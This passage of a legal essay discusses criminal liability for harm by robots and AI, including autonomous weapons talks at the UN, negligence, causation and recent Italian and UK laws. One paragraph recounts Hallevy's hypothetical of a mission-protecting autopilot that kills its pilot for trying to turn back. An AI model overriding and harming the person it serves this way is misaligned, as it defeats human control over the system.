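The American roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed to solve the problem within the robot itself. In a 2007 report, he described a component that would check each planned use of lethal force against the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and block any that would break them. Another component would make human operators explicitly accept responsibility before a mission. Arkin thought such robots might eventually behave better than human soldiers, because they would not shoot out of fear or anger. Schneier, in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, quotes his description of the first steps toward this goal as "very preliminary and subject to major revision".

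Pagallo doubts that engineers can turn the laws of war into a program in this way. The rule on proportionality, for example, forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. To program that rule, an engineer has to decide in advance how many civilian deaths are excessive for each kind of target, although the law leaves this judgement to a commander who knows the situation. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, whom Pagallo cites, raised the more basic objection that robots could not reliably tell civilians from fighters. Image recognition has improved greatly since then, which weakens Sharkey's objection more than Pagallo's, because a machine that correctly identifies everyone in a street could still lack an agreed standard for what is excessive.

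Arkin's plan also affects who is responsible for a mistake. If the program wrongly approves an attack and the commander had good reason to rely on it, then the people who wrote the standard and the officials who approved it made the important decision much earlier. Few of them would have had the intent that a war crime requires.

### The talks at the United Nations

Pagallo wants states to settle these questions through a United Nations agreement, as they did for chemical and biological weapons. He cites a 2010 report to the General Assembly, which urged the Secretary-General to convene experts on whether "lethal force should ever be permitted to be fully automated". *The Laws of Robots* credits the report to Christof Heyns, the UN's Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, but his predecessor, Philip Alston, wrote it, and lawyers usually cite it as his. Heyns took over the post in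 August 2010 and argued for the proposal at the Assembly that autumn, which probably explains the error.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. A group of governmental experts, the GGE on LAWS (lethal autonomous weapons systems), spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement. The group's December draft, *Rolling text* (2025), came very close to Pagallo's position. It stated that responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines" and would require states to operate such weapons within a responsible chain of human command.

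The draft also dealt with the unpredictability on which Sparrow's argument depends. It would have prohibited the use of a weapon whose effects in an attack nobody can anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. States were also to ensure that a weapon could not significantly change its mission parameters without a human, including by learning during the operation. Under these rules, commanders would seldom use a weapon as unpredictable as Sparrow's aircraft, and they would find it harder to claim surprise if they ignored the rules. But the draft left existing law to determine when a commander is guilty of a crime.

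The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, and it kept a part on responsibility and accountability. At a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that the outcome fell well below its expectations. It said that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also found that the report did not reflect all the progress of the talks, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

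The review conference in November did not open those negotiations. According to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the convention's 128 member countries agreed early on 21 November to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons and to have experts report back in 2028. The decision does not mention a legally binding instrument, so the result could be optional rules. The convention works by consensus, which let Russia block formal negotiations all week, and the United States proposed five more years of talks on voluntary guidelines. Countries that wanted binding rules, including Austria and Brazil, softened their positions in the final hours because they feared getting nothing.

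Halfway through the conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one. Most governments now accept some form of Pagallo's principle that people must answer for what these weapons do, but they have not agreed on what a commander must know or control before using one. Until they do, prosecutors have to rely on war crimes law written for human soldiers.

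## Harm by robots that nobody intended

Pagallo finds the real gap in criminal law in cases where nobody behind the robot intended any harm. If a gang sends a robot to rob a shop, there is someone to prosecute who intended the crime. Without such intent, the prosecutor usually has to rely on negligence, and Pagallo doubts that negligence fits machines that learn.

### What a maker or owner can foresee

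A person is negligent if she fails to take the care a reasonable person would take against a foreseeable danger. Hallevy applies natural-probable-consequence liability both to people whose planned crimes turn out differently and to people who planned no crime at all. In his example of the second kind, an engineer programs an autopilot to protect its mission. When the human pilot tries to turn back because of a storm, the program treats him as a threat to the mission and kills him. The engineer did not want anyone to die, but Hallevy would hold him liable for a negligent killing if a reasonable programmer would have foreseen the death.

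Pagallo objects that both the maker and the owner may be unable to foresee what a learning robot does. One of his examples is a robot that attacks a guest at a garden party. Suppose it has served drinks for months without trouble, and then mistakes a guest's sudden wave for an assault on the host. The owner has never seen it hit anyone, and the garden is unknown to the maker. Pagallo also imagines identical cars that behave differently after some weeks with different owners. If one of them learns from an impatient owner to follow too closely and hits a cyclist, the owner can say he did not know he was teaching it, and the maker can say the car was safe when it left the factory.

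Cars have mostly not developed that way. Manufacturers usually train driving software centrally and send the same version to many vehicles, so engineers can test a change before customers use it. The example fits today's AI assistants better, since many of them store information about their users, and two copies of the same model can soon act differently. A negligence charge also remains possible in the example, because the manufacturer decides whether a product keeps learning after the sale. A firm that let its cars learn to tailgate from customers would have been careless long before any particular crash.

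Gless, Silverman and Weigend made a broader version of this argument in 2016. They wrote that anyone who lets a self-teaching robot interact with people can foresee that it might get out of control and cause harm, and that this alone may be enough for negligence. On this view, the seller cannot use the robot's unpredictability as a defense, because he knew about it when he sold the robot.

To find someone negligent, courts generally require foresight of the kind of harm and roughly how it might happen, but not of every detail. Anybody could predict that a strong machine moving among guests might hit one of them, even if nobody could predict that this robot would misread this wave. If that general prediction were enough, every seller of a learning robot would be guilty whenever one hurt somebody, and negligence would become strict liability. Gless and her co-authors avoid this result. Because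 many robots bring large social benefits, they would punish only people who neglect reasonable measures to control the risk.

Suppose a firm sells 100,000 garden robots, and its tests suggest that one in 10,000 will injure somebody within a year. The firm expects about ten injuries, but this does not make it negligent, just as carmakers are not negligent merely because they know people will die in their cars. The prosecutor must identify a precaution that a reasonable firm would have taken, such as limiting the force of the robot's arms. If the firm took every such precaution, the injury was an accident. This is not obviously a gap in the law, since criminal courts also let people go free after accidents with older machines.

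### Robots and dangerous animals

Pagallo considers whether the law could treat learning robots like dangerous animals. Like these robots, dogs from the same litter turn out differently with different owners. An owner who knows his dog bites and lets it loose among guests is plainly careless. Some legislatures go further. Under Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act 1991, an owner can be guilty if his dog is dangerously out of control, even if it had never shown aggression before.

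Pagallo finds the analogy insufficient, and there are good reasons to agree. People have lived with dogs for thousands of years and know roughly what a dog can do, but they have no such experience of a new kind of robot. A manufacturer can also change a robot's behaviour overnight with an update. If an update made the garden robot aggressive, its owner would be like someone whose dog was secretly retrained by a stranger. And a robot may act on data from several other programs owned by different firms, which makes it hard to say what caused the attack.

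### Alef and the failure of causation

Pagallo takes the phrase "failure of causation" from *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences* by Karnow (1996), an American lawyer and former federal prosecutor. Karnow predicted that people would delegate decisions to groups of programs running on many machines. In his simplest example, a program detects that its user keeps phoning people in one area and has a trip there in the calendar, so it books a flight without being asked. He argued that errors in larger systems would arise from many human and machine components, none of which could have produced the error alone. Engineers could make such a system predictable only by removing the flexibility that made it useful.

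Pagallo's main illustration is Karnow's hypothetical system Alef, an intelligent programming environment that handles air-traffic control. After a fatal accident, investigators might find only a long series of interactions among programs, with no broken part or foolish instruction. Karnow argued that the system's unpredictability absolves the humans and that the failure of causation absolves the programs.

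Lawyers usually begin with the but-for test, under which conduct caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Suppose that three programs check whether a runway is clear, and that a plane may land if at least two of them report that it is. A van has broken down on the runway, but all three programs report that the runway is clear, and the plane hits the van. If only one program had detected the van, the other two reports would still have allowed the plane to land. The but-for test therefore gives the absurd result that none of the three reports caused the crash.

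A second test avoids this problem by treating something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the harm. Given the van and the approaching plane, the reports of A and B were sufficient for the crash, but B's report alone would not have been. A's report was therefore a cause, and the same reasoning shows that B's and C's reports were causes too.

But the second test can count too many things as causes. If a thousand programs had each made a small adjustment to the landing decision, the test might count all thousand as causes, including those that worked exactly as their makers intended. Both tests also require investigators to know what the programs would have done under other conditions. If B and C had learned from A's earlier reports, they would have been different programs without A, and perhaps nobody could say how different. Good records would solve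 part of this problem, since investigators could rerun the saved versions and change one report at a time. They would still have to find out whether anyone had been careless.

### Experts and contracts

Pagallo offers two partial remedies. Experts can establish what the robot did, and contracts can specify in advance how it should work. If the maker promises in the sales contract that the garden robot will stop whenever a person comes within a metre, an expert can judge the attack against that promise. If the robot failed to stop, suspicion would fall on the maker, unless the owner had switched the function off. But the guest never signed the contract, and private parties cannot decide between themselves what counts as a crime. In a criminal court, the contract is only evidence of what the maker and the owner knew and promised.

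Pagallo's later work helps to explain a difficulty with expert evidence. In 2018 he and Serena Quattrocolo, a scholar of criminal procedure, published a handbook chapter, *The impact of AI on criminal law, and its twofold procedures*. Her university's catalogue lists only her as its author, but Ligeti cites both in a concept paper on AI and criminal justice, and refers to the chapter for its parallel between the criminal liability of companies and that of AI. According to the catalogue's abstract, evidence that computers generate automatically can be very informative, but the models behind it are so opaque that a defendant can hardly ever show that it is unreliable. Access to the data is therefore a question of equality of arms, the principle that each side in a trial must have a fair chance to present its case.

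This difficulty affects owners on trial more than manufacturers. A manufacturer knows the system better than the prosecutor does, but an owner could face a log that only the manufacturer can interpret, and the manufacturer would have a strong reason to blame the owner.

### How much of the gap is criminal

Pagallo's account of unforeseen harm uses the civil-law concepts of plaintiffs, shared fault and insurance. Karnow's article is also about compensation. He proposes a "Turing Registry" that would pay people injured by intelligent programs, and nobody would have to prove which program was responsible.

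Civil courts can sometimes award damages even when it is uncertain who caused an injury. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, describes foreseeability and proximate cause as the most discussed problems in AI liability, and considers market share liability very well suited to AI. Californian judges introduced that doctrine in 1980 for a harmful drug that many firms had sold. If a patient could not tell whose pills had caused the injury, each firm she sued could owe damages in proportion to its market share. A criminal court cannot divide guilt for a killing among several software firms in this way.

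Criminal law's stricter standard of proof widens the gap. Suppose an expert thinks it 60 per cent likely that a careless update caused the garden robot's attack. In many countries that evidence would be enough for the guest to win damages but not for a criminal conviction. Italy's Court of Cassation held in the *Franzese* case of 2002, which concerned a doctor's omissions, that statistical probability alone cannot establish causation in a criminal trial. The judge must be convinced that the omission caused this particular death.

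Some of the gap comes from choices that legislators made long before robots existed. Article 590 of the Italian penal code punishes negligent injury in general. English law has no such general offence, although gross negligence that causes a death can be manslaughter. If the garden robot broke the guest's arm, a careless owner might be guilty in Turin but not in London, whether or not the robot could learn.

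Shared fault is less of an obstacle in criminal law than Pagallo's civil-law language suggests. A guest who teased the robot might receive less compensation, but the teasing would not by itself acquit a careless owner. A prosecutor does not have to identify a single main cause, so a court can convict both a maker and an owner if the carelessness of each contributed to a death. The gap in criminal responsibility is therefore much narrower than the example of an air-traffic system with a thousand programs might suggest. It consists of harm that nobody carelessly caused, which may not deserve punishment, and harm that somebody probably did carelessly cause, but for which there is too little evidence to convict.

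### The death in Tempe

The best-known prosecution over an automated vehicle belongs to neither group. It followed the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car killed on 18 March 2018 as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. Vasquez had been looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show.

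The Board named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging the company. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

It was quite easy to find somebody to blame in Tempe, although Pagallo worries that the law may leave nobody to blame. His remedy of expert fact-finding worked well. The investigators reconstructed what the software had registered to within a fraction of a second, so there was no failure of causation. The danger was also foreseeable, since Uber employed Vasquez to guard against it. If the outcome seems unjust, it is because only the person nearest to the machine was convicted, although her employer had made several of the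 decisions that led to the death. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in that position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

### New offences

Pagallo leaves the remaining gap to legislators because of the principle of legality, and his precedent is the creation of computer crimes in the early 1990s. In the mid-1980s, two British men broke into Prince Philip's electronic mailbox. Prosecutors charged them with forgery because no law against hacking existed, and in 1988 the House of Lords held that entering someone else's password was not forgery. Parliament passed the Computer Misuse Act two years later. Italy added its own computer crimes in 1993. They included computer fraud, which was needed because ordinary fraud required deceiving a human being.

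The parallel is imperfect because the hackers acted intentionally, and the law only lacked an offence that covered what they did. When a learning robot injures a guest, existing offences already describe the injury, but there may be nobody at fault. A new offence cannot change that, though legislators can punish earlier conduct that made the injury more likely, or punish without requiring fault.

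Italy has mostly chosen to punish earlier conduct. Its Law 132, published in the Gazzetta Ufficiale as *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), created an offence of spreading deceptive AI-generated images, videos or voices of a person without their consent. This offence resembles the computer crimes of the 1990s because the offender acts deliberately. The law also required the government to write further criminal rules, which it set out in a draft, the *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026). The draft became Legislative Decree 160 of 2026, which changed the penal code from 30 September, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026).

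The decree's new article 437-bis covers people who omit safety measures in high-risk AI systems or unlawfully alter such systems. According to Troccoli (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale, arrivano i primi reati specifici*, the omission must create a concrete danger to people's lives, public safety or national security, so breaking a procedural rule is not enough. The maximum of ten years in prison applies when someone endangers the security of the state by altering a system. In *AI: Failure to implement security measures is a criminal offence* (2026), Piva explained that the offence in the June draft required intent or gross negligence and also applied to professional users.

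This offence avoids part of the causation problem, because the prosecutor has to prove that the omission created a danger, but not that it injured anybody. In civil cases, the decree presumes the causal link between a violation and the damage. A criminal court could not easily presume this link, because the accused would then have to prove his innocence.

Companies can also be liable for the new offence, as Rinaldini (2026) explains. Italian law calls this liability administrative, although criminal courts impose it. A company can be liable even if nobody identifies the employee who committed the offence, which helps when a large engineering team has been careless and each member blames another. But somebody must still have committed the offence, so the rule does not cover the harder case that Weigend considers in *Forms of Robot Liability*, where no individual was reckless or negligent in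 producing, coding or training the robot.

A maker who took all the required measures therefore remains innocent, whatever the robot has learned since. The offence also covers only high-risk systems, a category from the European Union's AI Act. A second decree, in force since 23 October 2026, implements the Act in Italy, as Studio Cataldi notes in *L'attuazione italiana dell'AI Act*. The Act leaves most requirements for cars to separate rules on vehicle approval. Lawyers may well disagree about whether article 437-bis covers a self-driving car, which would make one of Pagallo's examples a hard case.

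In the United Kingdom, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes the person in the driver's seat of an authorised self-driving car immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. She can still be guilty of other offences, such as driving without insurance, and she becomes responsible for the driving again if the car signals her to take over and gives her enough time. The company behind the car does not become guilty of careless driving in her place. Regulators can fine it or withdraw its authorisation, and it commits a crime if it gives them false safety information or withholds what they need. The offence is more serious if a death or serious injury follows.

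Parliament deliberately created an immunity of the kind Pagallo classes as I-3. If an authorised car killed a pedestrian because of an unforeseeable error, and the company had been honest with the regulators, there might be no one to convict. The victim's family could still claim compensation from the car's insurer under a 2018 act. The immunity would not have protected Vasquez, because Uber was still testing its software and relied on her to watch the road.
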